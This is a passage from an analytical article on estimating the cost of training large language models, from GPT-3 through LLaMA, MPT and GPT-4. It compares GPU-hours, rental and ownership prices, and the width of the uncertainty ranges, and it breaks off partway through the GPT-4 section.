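Estimates from late 2022 of what the developers actually spent were higher for GPT-3 and similar for OPT. The estimate for GPT-3's final run was $12 million, with a 90 percent range of $5 million to $33 million, and the estimate for OPT-175B's was $1.7 million, with a range of $1.5 million to $2.3 million. The figure from Meta's log falls within the OPT-175B range, but the $3.6 million for two full months is above it.

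The GPT-3 estimate works out to $3.38 for each of the 3.55 million V100-hours, more than twice Li's price. Nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft knows what OpenAI paid per hour. At $1.50 an hour, the cost is close to the bottom of the range. The bottom seems more likely than the top because the top would require a price of more than $9 an hour.

By these estimates, the cost of replicating GPT-3 fell to a seventh in two years, mainly because of better chips. In 2022 Google Cloud charged similar prices for a V100 and an A100, although the A100 did several times as much work in an hour.

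The 2022 estimates also included a cheaper replication using the Chinchilla formula, with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens. This needs 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, 4 percent less than MosaicML's recipe. The estimated cost was $960,000 (range $380,000 to $2.6 million) at undiscounted cloud prices and $290,000 for a developer with its own hardware. MosaicML's $450,000 is between the two. For nearly the same amount of computation, the cost varied by more than a factor of three depending on how the developer got its chips, as much as it did with the change of recipe.

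### The estimates compared

The table's prices for OPT-175B, BLOOM and MosaicML's recipe are cost divided by GPU-hours. MosaicML's hours assume 40 percent utilization. The V100 rows use a peak of 125 TFLOP/s and the others use 312. All rows cover only the final training run and exclude staff and experiments.

| Run | Training FLOP | GPU-hours | Effective utilization | Price per GPU-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
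| GPT-3 on V100s, assumed speed | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3.11 million | 22% | $1.50 | $4.6 million |
| GPT-3 on V100s, measured speed | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3.55 million | 20% | $1.50 | $5.3 million |
| GPT-3 repeated on A100s, 2020 prices | 3.15 × 10^23 | 835,000 | 34% | $1.45 to $4.10 | $1.2 million to $3.4 million |
| GPT-3 repeated with ByteDance's software, 2026 price | 3.15 × 10^23 | 516,000 | 54% | $1.64 | $850,000 |
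| OPT-175B, estimated | 3.15 × 10^23 | 787,000 | 36% | $1.91 | $1.5 million |
| OPT-175B, from Meta's log | 3.15 × 10^23 | 787,000 | 36% | $2.52 | $1.98 million |
| OPT-175B, if Meta held the cluster for 60 days | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1.43 million | 20% | $2.52 | $3.6 million |
| BLOOM, estimated from the planned hours | 3.87 × 10^23 | 1.16 million | 30% | $1.71 | $1.99 million |
| BLOOM, from the grant | 3.87 × 10^23 | 1.08 million | 32% | $1.11 | $1.2 million |
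| MosaicML's 30-billion-parameter recipe | 1.10 × 10^23 | 244,000 | 40% | $1.84 | $450,000 |

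## Estimates for LLaMA and similar models

Outsiders estimating the cost of training GPT-3 had to guess both how fast the chips ran and what an hour on them cost. For LLaMA, they no longer had to guess the chips' speed, because Touvron and colleagues at Meta published the A100-hours for all four model sizes in February 2023. That July, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported a total of 3,311,616 A100-hours for its four models.

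Training the largest LLaMA model, which has 65.2 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 5.48 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30 to 50 percent utilization, that would require between 975,000 and 1.63 million A100-hours. The published figure is 1,022,362 A100-hours, so the main remaining unknown is the hourly price.

### Checking the hours

The hours in the table are for 80 GB A100s. The last column is calculated from the other three, using six operations per parameter per token.

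| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A100-hours | Effective utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 82,432 | 43% |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 135,168 | 51% |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 530,432 | 46% |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1,022,362 | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 184,320 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 2.0 trillion | 368,640 | 38% |
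| Llama 2 34B | 34 billion | 2.0 trillion | 1,038,336 | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 1,720,320 | 43% |

The LLaMA paper contains enough detail to check the 65B figure in two ways. The run used 2,048 A100s for about 21 days, which is 1,032,192 A100-hours, 1 percent more than the table gives. Each GPU processed about 380 tokens per second, and at that speed 1.4 trillion tokens take 1,023,392 A100-hours, 0.1 percent more than the table gives.

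The second match is so close that Meta seems to have calculated the A100-hours from the training speed instead of taking them from a log. At 380 tokens per second each, 2,048 GPUs would finish in 20.8 days without stopping, and running them for exactly that long uses 1,022,362 A100-hours. The checks therefore show that the paper's numbers agree with one another, but not that the run went without interruptions, and the real run probably took somewhat longer.

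At 380 tokens per second, each GPU performs 149 TFLOP/s, or 48 percent of its peak. That is high for 2,048 GPUs working on one model. Touvron and colleagues attribute their efficiency partly to storing the activations that take the most computation to produce, so the GPUs had less to recompute. They also had the GPUs exchange data while calculating, as far as possible.

Llama 2's utilization is lower than LLaMA's. Part of the reason is that Meta doubled the context length, which adds attention work that the rule of six leaves out, but only about 4 percent for a model as wide as LLaMA-65B. The 34B model has the lowest utilization, and it ran on GPUs limited to 350 watts instead of 400, which may have slowed them. The GPU-hour figure for the 70B model is exactly what 2,048 GPUs would use in 35 days. If Meta took it from a schedule, it may include some idle time, which would make it a better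 guide to a rental bill than the LLaMA figure.

### What the hours cost

Soon after LLaMA came out, the software developer Simon Willison estimated that training the smallest model cost about $82,432, using a rule of thumb of $1 per A100-hour and assuming that everything went right on the first run. In May 2023, Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* listed reserved 80 GB A100s from MosaicML, which Databricks later bought, at $2.50 per hour. The table applies these two prices and three from the earlier price record to Meta's A100-hours.

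| Price per A100-hour | LLaMA-65B | Llama 2 70B | All four Llama 2 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00, Willison's rule of thumb, March 2023 | $1.0 million | $1.7 million | $3.3 million |
| $1.45, Amazon, three-year contract, November 2020 | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | $4.8 million |
| $1.64, Silicon Data index, November 2026 | $1.7 million | $2.8 million | $5.4 million |
| $2.50, MosaicML, reserved, May 2023 | $2.6 million | $4.3 million | $8.3 million |
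| $4.10, Amazon, on-demand, November 2020 to May 2025 | $4.2 million | $7.1 million | $13.6 million |

The estimated cost of the 65B run varies by a factor of four with the GPU price, compared with a factor of 1.7 from uncertainty about utilization. For a customer in early 2023, $2.6 million seems the best single estimate. It uses MosaicML's price, which dates from three months after the model, applies to the version of the A100 used for the run, and comes from a company that rented out large blocks of connected GPUs. The two Amazon prices are for the 40 GB version, and $1 an hour was optimistic for a cluster of 2,048 GPUs.

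None of these figures is what Meta spent, since it trained Llama 2 on its own clusters.

### Why the hours are in carbon tables

Meta published the hours to show how it had calculated carbon emissions. For LLaMA, it multiplied the energy used by the US average of 0.385 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which gave 173 tons for the 65B model. Meta applied the same average to BLOOM and got 183 tons, because it wanted to compare the models as if they had all trained in one data center. With the low-carbon electricity that BLOOM actually used, the figure is 27 tons. The hours don't depend on where the data center is, so they are more useful to an outsider than the emissions.

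An estimator can also recover A100-hours from a paper that used Meta's formula for LLaMA but published only the emissions. Under Meta's power assumptions for LLaMA, one ton of carbon dioxide corresponds to about 5,900 A100-hours.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of training the models in these tables. *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (2023) uses a US electricity price of 14.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the 449 megawatt-hours for LLaMA-65B cost about $66,000, less than 3 percent of the $2.6 million rental estimate.

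Both of Meta's carbon tables also cover only pre-training. The Llama 2 table leaves out the work of turning the base models into chatbots, and the LLaMA table leaves out most of the roughly five months that Meta spent developing the models on 2,048 A100s. But the Llama 2 total includes the 34B model, which Meta didn't release with the others. The three released models took 2.27 million A100-hours.

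An idle GPU costs as much to rent as a busy one but uses much less power, so someone calculating emissions also has less reason to count idle chips than someone calculating cost.

### A second 65B run

K2, an open model from the research project LLM360, gives some idea of what the LLaMA figure leaves out. It has 65 billion parameters and a design based on LLaMA-65B (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *LLM360 K2*). The team trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, plus 69 billion more in a later stage for long documents, using 480 A100s with 80 GB of memory each on NVIDIA's cloud.

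Twice during training, the model's loss jumped and stayed high for more than 100 steps, so the team resumed from an earlier checkpoint. The paper's emissions figures imply about 1.15 million A100-hours for the run and about 350,000 more for these loss spikes. Hardware failed almost every week, so the team kept four spare servers with eight GPUs each.

If a customer had also rented the spares for the whole time, the total would be about 1.6 million A100-hours, or $4 million at $2.50 an hour, which is over 50% more than the $2.6 million for LLaMA-65B. LLaMA may have had fewer problems, since loss spikes are partly due to luck. But a newcomer planning a similar run would be unwise to budget for only a million hours.

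### MosaicML's times and prices

MosaicML trained its MPT-7B model on 440 A100s with 40 GB of memory for about 9.5 days, or 100,320 A100-hours. At the company's published price of $2 per A100-hour for reserved GPUs of this type, that comes to $200,640. MosaicML announced the cost as about $200,000.

MPT-7B and LLaMA-7B are unusually easy to compare because both have 6.7 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens. MPT-7B took 22 percent more A100-hours. Its effective utilization was 36 percent, below the 40 to 60 percent that Databricks advertises for models of this kind. Part of the difference is probably because MosaicML counted all the time from the start of the job to the end, including restarts after four hardware failures, periodic tests and saving copies of the model. At MosaicML's price for 80 GB chips, LLaMA-7B would have cost $206,000 to train, almost the same as MPT-7B.

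The estimated cost of a training run can depend on the date of the price list. By 22 June 2023, seven weeks after the MPT-7B announcement, MosaicML had raised its price for the 40 GB A100 from $2 to $2.50 an hour. At the new price, the MPT-7B run would have cost $251,000. For the larger MPT-30B, training on the first trillion tokens takes about 350,000 A100-hours at the utilization Databricks reported, which would cost about $870,000 at the June price and $700,000 at the May price. On H100s at $5 an hour, it would cost about $710,000, since each H100 did the work of 2.44 A100s.

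These are MosaicML's list prices for customers, and they don't show what the company paid. It trained MPT-30B mostly on A100s in Oracle's cloud, on terms that aren't public. MosaicML also had a reason to make training look cheap. Willison (2023) thought it was releasing the MPT-7B models mainly to demonstrate how inexpensive and powerful its training service was.

The $200,000 figure is still plausible, because MosaicML was offering GPUs to customers at that rate and would have had to honor it. The price also included software that restarted the run automatically after each failure. But it was one seller's rate for reserved GPUs. At Amazon's prices, the same 100,320 hours would have cost $145,000 on a three-year contract and $411,000 on demand. For comparing MPT-7B with other models, it is better to use MosaicML's hours and apply the same hourly price to every model.

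The company's looser claims deserve more suspicion. In its press release for MPT-30B, which appears in AIwire's *MosaicML Releases Open-Source MPT-30B LLMs* (2023), it describes the cost as "orders of magnitude lower" than estimates for GPT-3. But Li's estimate is only about five times $870,000, and even the top of the range estimated in 2022, $33 million, is less than 40 times as much.

### Smaller models, more text

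GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, far more than any of these models, but it was trained on much less text. The table compares them, using the projected hours for repeating GPT-3's training on A100s. The MPT-30B row covers the model's first trillion training tokens.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Training compute compared with GPT-3 | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, repeated on A100s | 1.7 | 1 | 835,000 |
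| LLaMA-13B | 77 | 0.25 | 135,168 |
| MPT-30B | 33 | 0.6 | 350,000 |
| LLaMA-65B | 21 | 1.7 | 1,022,362 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29 | 2.7 | 1,720,320 |

A smaller model isn't necessarily cheaper to train. LLaMA-65B has little more than a third of GPT-3's parameters but needed 74 percent more computation. It took only 22 percent more A100-hours than the GPT-3 projection because its chips ran at 48 percent utilization, compared with 34 percent in the projection.

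Touvron and colleagues trained their smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla paper recommended because they cared about the cost of using a model as well as the cost of training it. The Chinchilla paper recommended 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, but they found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. Extra training is a one-time cost, while a smaller model is cheaper every time someone uses it. Developers who follow this reasoning spend more on training than they need to for a given quality, so LLaMA-7B's training cost isn't the minimum for a model that good.

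LLaMA-13B is the better comparison for the cost of training a model of GPT-3's quality by 2023. It beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and at $2.50 per A100-hour its training would cost $338,000, about a sixth of the cost of repeating GPT-3's training at the same price. Five months before LLaMA came out, MosaicML had projected a cost of $450,000 for a model of GPT-3's quality. LLaMA-13B needed 29 percent less computation than MosaicML's recipe, so the projection now looks cautious.

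### Who still publishes GPU-hours

Meta has continued to publish GPU-hours for models trained on newer chips. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), it reported 7.38 million H100-hours for Llama 4, with 5.0 million for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick, again alongside an emissions estimate.

Most other developers of open models disclose less. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the training costs of 13 small open models to compare with their own. Only Llama 3.2 3B, another Meta model, had a usable count of GPU-hours. For three more, the developers gave the number of chips and the length of the run. For the other nine, Luo and colleagues had to work from the numbers of parameters and tokens, and only one of these models had a published utilization.

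Developers who released their data and training code were also more likely to disclose chip time. They reported chip-hours, or the number of chips and days of training, for three of their five models, compared with one of the eight models whose developers released little more than the finished model. Developers disclosed the least about some of the newest models. The team tested Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and MiniCPM5, all from 2026, but didn't estimate their training costs because it excluded models with neither chip time nor a usable token count.

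When a developer had reported only the number of training tokens, Luo and colleagues usually assumed H100s at 70 percent utilization, which they acknowledged would mostly give a lower bound. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face trained on 11 trillion tokens, this assumption gives about 79,000 H100-hours, or $258,000 at the paper's price of $3.25 per hour. The reported chips and days come to 221,184 H100-hours, or $719,000, which implies an effective utilization of about 25 percent.

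So in a comparison like this one, Hugging Face's model looks almost three times as expensive as it would if the company had disclosed less. Readers of such rankings need to know which models have reported hours before they can conclude that one developer was more efficient than another.

The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish their models or the details an outsider would need to examine the training. Anyone estimating the training cost of these models therefore has to guess both the GPU-hours and the price per hour.

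Smaller research groups still report A100-hours, sometimes more carefully than the large companies. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026), a November paper on models for controlling robots, gives 13,800 to 14,300 A100-hours for 30 training runs, which would cost about $23,000 in total at Silicon Data's price that month. The hours are the number of GPUs allocated to each job multiplied by how long the job lasted, including startup and saving copies of the model. This is much closer to how a cloud company would bill than a figure calculated from training speed.

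## How far the estimate moves when the assumptions change

In the cost identity, cost is proportional to training compute and the hourly price, and inversely proportional to utilization, so errors in these inputs multiply. An estimator who assumes a price 20 percent too low and a utilization 20 percent too high gets 0.8/1.2 of the true cost, which is a third too low.

Two estimates of the cost of training GPT-3 on V100s differ by a factor of 4.2. Li's is $4.6 million, while Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) puts the hardware cost at $1.1 million. Li used a rental price of $1.50 an hour. Epoch AI spread a V100's purchase price over two years of use, which comes to $0.52 an hour. Li used 25 percent of the chip's peak speed, and Epoch AI used 35 percent. The hourly cost accounts for a factor of 2.9 and utilization for a factor of 1.4. Together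 they account for a factor of 4.0, almost all of the difference.

Because utilization is in the denominator, each percentage point matters more when utilization is low. Going from 20 to 25 percent cuts the cost by a fifth, but going from 45 to 50 percent cuts it by only a tenth.

### A run the size of GPT-3

A run the size of GPT-3 (3.15 × 10^23 FLOP) takes about 561,000 A100-hours at 50 percent utilization and 1.4 million at 20 percent. Most of the utilization rates that Epoch AI found in 2023 were between those two percentages. A wide but realistic price range is $1.00 per A100-hour, Willison's rule of thumb, to $4.10, Amazon's on-demand price until mid-2025.

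| Utilization | A100-hours | Cost at $1.00 | Cost at $2.00 | Cost at $4.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,402,000 | $1.40 million | $2.80 million | $5.75 million |
| 30% | 935,000 | $0.93 million | $1.87 million | $3.83 million |
| 40% | 701,000 | $0.70 million | $1.40 million | $2.87 million |
| 50% | 561,000 | $0.56 million | $1.12 million | $2.30 million |

The highest cost is about ten times the lowest, since the highest utilization is 2.5 times the lowest and the highest price is 4.1 times the lowest.

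$1.40 million appears twice in the table, for 20 percent utilization at $1.00 and for 40 percent at $2.00. An estimate can match a developer's disclosed cost even if the assumed utilization and price are both wrong by a factor of two, so a match is weak evidence for either assumption.

### Why the extremes overstate the range

The run costs $0.56 million only with both the best utilization and the lowest price. Suppose each input has a 90 percent chance of falling within its range and a 5 percent chance of falling beyond each end. If the two errors are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help predict the other, the chance that both inputs fall beyond their low-cost ends is 1 in 400. The tenfold range would then contain the true cost about 98 percent of the time, although each input's range has only 90 percent confidence.

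The standard formula for combining independent errors in a product adds the squares of the relative uncertainties, according to *Combining uncertainty components*, a guide from NIST, the US standards institute. The formula is an approximation for small errors, and the errors here are large. The middle of the utilization range is 35 percent, give or take 43 percent of that value, and the middle of the price range is $2.55, give or take 61 percent. The formula gives $2.0 million, give or take 74 percent, or $0.5 million to $3.6 million. The top is too low, because a run at 20 percent utilization would cost $3.6 million even at the middle price. With somewhat larger errors, the bottom of the range would be negative.

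Working with logarithms avoids both problems. It means assuming that each input is lognormal, so that its logarithm follows the usual bell curve. Being too high by a factor of two is then as likely as being too low by a factor of two. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Divide the top of each range by the bottom. This gives 2.5 for utilization and 4.1 for price.
2. Take the natural logarithms, 0.916 and 1.411.
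3. Square them, add the squares and take the square root. This gives √(0.840 + 1.991) = 1.682.
4. Convert back from logarithms. Since e^1.682 is 5.4, the top of the combined range is 5.4 times the bottom.
5. Find the middle by multiplying the two extreme costs and taking the square root, which gives $1.8 million. Divide and multiply this by the square root of 5.4 to get the ends of the range.

The result is a range of $0.8 million to $4.2 million, with the same 90 percent confidence as the input ranges. The high end is about five times the low end, instead of ten times.

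The lognormal assumption doesn't matter much here. If the inputs instead can't fall outside their ranges, and every value inside is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the cost spans a factor of 5.0. The input ranges matter more, and they depend partly on judgment.

Price accounts for 70 percent of the sum of squares in step 3. But part of the price range comes from differences between contracts, not from uncertainty. Someone who wants the on-demand cost at Amazon in 2021 can look up the price, which leaves only the 2.5-fold range from utilization.

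### When the hours are known

If Meta hadn't published the A100-hours for LLaMA-65B, the same assumptions about utilization and price would give a cost of $1.3 million to $7.2 million, with a middle estimate of $3.1 million. With the published 1,022,362 hours, only the price is uncertain, and the range is $1.0 million to $4.2 million. The highest estimate falls from 5.4 to 4.1 times the lowest. The middle estimate also falls by a third, to $2.1 million, because the run's 48 percent utilization was near the top of the assumed range.

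Small errors in the published hours hardly widen the range. If the hours could be wrong by 10 percent either way, the 4.1-fold range would widen to about 4.2-fold. But if the hours leave out stoppages, the whole range is too low.

The table shows how wide the 90 percent range for the cost is, depending on what the estimator knows. The first row assumes that chip-hour estimates are accurate to within a factor of three, as Cottier and colleagues believed theirs were. They often had to estimate the training compute as well as the utilization.

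| What is known about the hours | Price between $1.00 and $4.10 | Price between $1.50 and $3.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate good to a factor of three either way | 14-fold | 10-fold |
| Training compute, with utilization of 20 to 50% | 5.4-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Training compute, with utilization of 30 to 50% | 4.5-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Published hours | 4.1-fold | 2-fold |

An estimator should therefore look for published hours first. For a poorly documented model, finding them reduces the span from 14-fold to 4.1-fold, while narrowing the price range reduces it only to 10-fold. If the training compute is already known, narrowing the price range helps more than finding the hours. Even then, it makes sense to start with the hours, because finding them in the developer's paper may take only a few minutes, and using them avoids mistakes such as assuming the wrong peak speed.

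The remaining effort should go into refining the price. For LLaMA-65B, the estimator could leave out on-demand prices, which a customer renting 2,048 GPUs probably would not have paid, and give more weight to MosaicML's reserved price of $2.50 per A100-hour. A range of $2.00 to $3.00 would give a cost of $2.0 million to $3.1 million.

### Simulating the whole estimate

The logarithm shortcut works for a simple product of lognormal inputs. Cottier and colleagues needed a more general approach for their ownership method, which starts from purchase prices and has more inputs. They gave each input a 90 percent range based loosely on data. For example, they found that a server cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as its GPUs bought singly, but they used a range of 1.3 to 2.1 because they had only three data points.

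A computer then drew a random value for every input, calculated the cost, and repeated this many times. Most inputs followed lognormal distributions. Utilization and the depreciation rate followed normal ones. Cottier and colleagues divided the simulated costs by their median and took the range that contained the middle 90 percent:

| Quantity | GPUs | Google's TPU chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of buying the hardware | 0.5 to 2 times the estimate | 0.2 to 4 times |
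| Amortized hardware cost plus energy | 0.3 to 4 times | 0.2 to 5 times |

The amortized cost is less certain than the purchase cost mainly because it depends on the chip-hours. Cottier and colleagues found that the results were most sensitive to the price of a GPU, known to within a factor of two, and the chip-hours, known to within a factor of three. Combining only those two uncertainties with the shortcut gives a factor of 3.7 in either direction, which covers nearly the whole range from the simulation. The other inputs have little effect in comparison. For example, when Cottier and colleagues changed their assumptions about when developers bought the hardware and started training, the average cost moved by 10 percent at most.

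These ranges don't transfer unchanged to rental estimates, which use a single hourly price in place of the ownership method's separate estimates for the GPU, the server and network around it, the loss of value and the electricity. Cottier and colleagues gave no such range for their rental estimates, but their factor of three for chip-hours still applies because both methods use the same hours. Combined with a price between $1.00 and $4.10, it happens to give a factor of 3.7 again. That range is too wide for a model like GPT-3, whose training compute is public, and much too wide for LLaMA.

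Epoch AI ran a simpler simulation in 2023, with four uncertain inputs. The hardware price, the training compute and the useful life of the hardware could each be off by a factor of two, and utilization could be anywhere from 10 to 60 percent. The 90 percent range was 0.2 to 5 times the estimate, a 25-fold span. Multiplying the extremes of the four inputs would have given a 384-fold span. This method overstates the span by a factor of about two when there are two inputs, but by a factor of 15 when there are four, which makes the result useless.

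### Errors that move together

All of this assumes the errors are independent. If they aren't, NIST's formula adds a term for their covariance, which measures how two errors vary together. In the GPT-3 example, this term widens the range if errors in price and utilization tend to push the cost in the same direction, and narrows it if they tend to push it in opposite directions.

Large clusters are an example of the second case. A customer who rents thousands of GPUs can usually negotiate a lower hourly price, but also has more stoppages, which add hours. At BLOOM's rate of one or two failures a week on 384 A100s, 2,048 GPUs would have between 5 and 11 a week, and each could stop the whole run. Most of the cost of these failures comes from the other GPUs, which sit idle while the run restarts. The broken chips are a minor cost. Cottier and colleagues calculated that even if two of BLOOM's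 GPUs had failed every week and none could be repaired, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years.

The effects of price and utilization on cost may also reinforce each other. A newcomer may pay the on-demand price and get low utilization from badly tuned software, while an experienced laboratory does better on both. It is hard to say whether this tendency or the opposite one is stronger. In the GPT-3 example, a correlation of −0.5 between the two effects would shrink the range from 5.4-fold to 3.5-fold, and +0.5 would widen it to 7.6-fold. Assuming independence seems reasonable when little is known about the developer, as long as the result isn't treated as exact.

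A more avoidable error can occur when the training compute was itself estimated from GPU-hours. Suppose a database lists a model's compute as 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP because someone assumed 30 percent utilization over a million A100-hours. Converting that figure back to hours at 40 percent utilization gives 750,000 hours, a quarter less than the original. Using 30 percent again would recover the original million, whether or not 30 percent was right. Checking the source of a FLOP figure before converting it can prevent this error, since the original hours may be available.

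### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

Averaging many estimates partly cancels random errors, but it doesn't remove an error that affects all of them in the same direction. Epoch AI collected three outside estimates of what it cost to train Google's PaLM, which were $9.2 million, $17 million and $23.1 million. Their average is $16.4 million, but all three used on-demand rental prices. Google trained PaLM in its own data center, and in August 2022 it was offering customers 37 percent off its latest AI chips for a one-year commitment and 55 percent off for three years. Epoch AI thought estimates of this kind were at least twice the true cost to the developer. If so, the average is no more accurate than the lowest of the three estimates, and probably less accurate.

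Averaging a larger sample also reduces independent errors but not shared ones. Cottier and colleagues had rental estimates for 36 leading models. If each estimate had an independent error of up to a factor of four, the error in their geometric mean would be only about 26 percent. But if every rental price were twice what developers paid, the mean would still be twice too high.

A constant bias in cost estimates does not affect their growth rate, because doubling every cost leaves the ratio between one year and the next unchanged. This is why Cottier and colleagues could trust their rental estimates for the trend but not for individual models. However, the bias may not be constant, because the discount for a long commitment seems to have shrunk since 2020. Figures from Amazon and Ornn suggest that on-demand A100 prices went from 2.9 times the three-year price in 2020 to 1.2 times in 2026.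 If so, using list prices throughout would understate the annual growth factor in what committed customers pay by about 14 percent.

The bias also differs between developers. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) uses rental prices to estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $191 million. Cottier and colleagues used the ownership method and got $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra. The rental estimate is about twice the ownership estimate for GPT-4 and more than six times the ownership estimate for Gemini Ultra, so the choice of method changes which model looks more expensive.

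Correcting for a known bias is better than widening the range to cover it. NIST's *Combined Standard Uncertainty* recommends correcting for each recognized systematic effect, then including only the uncertainty of the correction. For example, if a developer repeating GPT-3's training at Amazon's 2020 prices probably had a one- to three-year contract, the estimate should be $1.2 million to $2.0 million, not the on-demand cost of $3.4 million with a large margin of error on both sides.

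Epoch AI tried to correct for every bias it could identify in its 2023 estimates, which used purchase prices. The correction for negotiated discounts and falling hardware prices multiplied the estimates by about 0.46. The correction for cloud companies' profits, electricity and networking equipment, which the method had left out, multiplied them by 2.0. The two corrections nearly canceled, but Epoch AI still doubled its final best guess because estimates from other sources were much higher. That seems sensible, since the outside estimate for PaLM most similar to Epoch AI's own method was $10.4 million even after a 55 percent discount, compared with Epoch AI's $3.2 million.

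### How to report an estimate

A cost estimate should come with a range and with enough information for someone else to replace the assumptions. For LLaMA-65B, it could read:

Renting the A100s for LLaMA-65B's final training run would have cost about $2.6 million in spring 2023, with a range of $2.0 million to $3.1 million. This assumes Meta's published figure of 1.02 million hours on 80 GB A100s and a reserved price of $2.00 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

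An estimate should include the date of the rental price, because prices change, and the contract type, because it can affect the price more than the date does. If the run was years ago, the estimate should also include a note on whether it is adjusted for inflation. Stanford HAI's figures are adjusted, so they aren't directly comparable with a price from an old price list.

Stating what kind of range an estimate gives also helps. The $2.0 million to $3.1 million above is the cost at the two ends of the price range, while the $0.8 million to $4.2 million for a GPT-3-sized run is a 90 percent range that depends on assumed distributions. Calling either a "confidence interval" would be misleading. NIST reserves that term for cases where, among other conditions, every component of the uncertainty comes from statistical analysis, and much of the uncertainty here comes from judgment.

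Many published estimates have too many digits. A chart in Stanford HAI's report gives $4,324,883 for GPT-3 and $78,352,034 for GPT-4, although the text rounds the second figure to $78 million. Nobody can estimate these costs to the dollar, or even to the nearest $100,000 in GPT-4's case. A table of training costs from Epoch AI gives figures to one significant digit, such as $200,000 for a Google translation model. This reflects the uncertainty better, but rounding to one digit can change a number by up to a third.

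Two significant digits are a good compromise for the cost estimate. The rounding guide from NIST (2019) starts from the first two significant digits of the uncertainty. For the GPT-3-sized run, the range extends about $1.0 million below the middle and $2.4 million above it, so the estimate should be rounded to the nearest $0.1 million, which gives $1.8 million. The guide also says to round only at the end. Rounding 561,000 A100-hours to 600,000 before multiplying by the price would add 7 percent to the cost.

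## What the rental figure leaves out

Most leading developers own their chips or rent them on private terms, so a training run probably costs them less than a rental estimate suggests. But the estimate also excludes the large sums they spend on experiments, failed runs and staff before the final run starts. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

### What an A100-hour costs its owner

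The ownership method that Cottier and colleagues used charges a training run only for the value the chips lose during it, the amortized cost, plus electricity. For one A100 in a run that started in May 2022, it works like this:

1. Find the purchase cost. With its share of the server and network, a $15,000 A100 cost about $30,600 in 2020, as calculated earlier.
2. Reduce it to the value at the start of the run. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of value a year, which means dividing by 10^0.14, or 1.38, for each year. They count from 90 days after the GPU went on sale, which for the A100 is August 2020. After 1.75 years, the $30,600 has shrunk to $17,400.
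3. Work out the loss per hour. The value is falling at 0.14 × ln 10, or 32 percent a year. Multiplying $17,400 by 0.322 and dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives $0.64.
4. Add electricity. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPU servers draw 75 percent of their maximum power on average, and they add 10 percent for cooling and power distribution in a hyperscaler's data center. If the A100's share of the server's maximum is 800 watts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, this adds $0.05.

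The total is $0.69 per A100-hour. The third step calculates the loss of value linearly, which makes little difference for a run of a few weeks. Over a year, it would give a loss of 32 percent of the starting value instead of the correct 28 percent.

The same chip gets cheaper to use as it ages:

| Start of the run | Value of one A100 with its share of the cluster | Value lost per hour | With electricity |
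|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | $30,600 | $1.13 | $1.18 |
| August 2021 | $22,200 | $0.82 | $0.87 |
| May 2022 | $17,400 | $0.64 | $0.69 |
| July 2023 | $12,100 | $0.44 | $0.50 |
| November 2026 | $4,000 | $0.15 | $0.20 |

Rental prices were higher than the amortized cost throughout. *MosaicBERT* (2023), a paper on training a small language model cheaply, lists mid-2023 A100 prices from $1.10 an hour at Lambda to $5.00 at Google. Even the lowest is more than twice the amortized cost for that summer. Cottier and colleagues found an average gap of about a factor of two between the two methods.

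The ownership method leaves out interest, as well as the provider's profit and the running costs mentioned earlier. At an assumed 10 percent a year, interest on $17,400 of hardware comes to $0.20 an hour, which would raise the $0.69 by almost a third. The method also omits the value the chips lose while idle between jobs.

Two models have some independent record of cost, and neither method was closer for both. For OPT-175B, the ownership estimate was $700,000, 65 percent below the figure from Meta's log, while the rental estimate was only 25 percent below it. For BLOOM, the cost calculated from the grant was $1.2 million, and the ownership estimate of about $0.8 million was somewhat closer to it than the rental estimate. Cottier and colleagues recommend the ownership method for leading models wherever the data allow it. That seems right for a company that keeps a large fleet of chips busy,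 but I would treat the result as a lower bound.

The gap is widest for a developer that designs its own chips. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what a TPU v4 costs Google. They got $2,203 from manufacturing costs and $12,119 from the price of a comparable GPU, and used the geometric mean, about $5,200. This low hardware cost is a large part of why their estimate for Gemini Ultra is less than a sixth of the rental estimate.

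### GPT-4 from $40 million to $800 million

OpenAI has never published the chip-hours for GPT-4, so estimates of its cost rely on leaks. SemiAnalysis published Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* in July 2023, and its details soon spread on Twitter. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) repeated its training cost estimate of about $63 million. A summary reposted as *GPT-4 Tokens* gives the inputs: 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 32 to 36 percent, and a price of about $1 per A100-hour.

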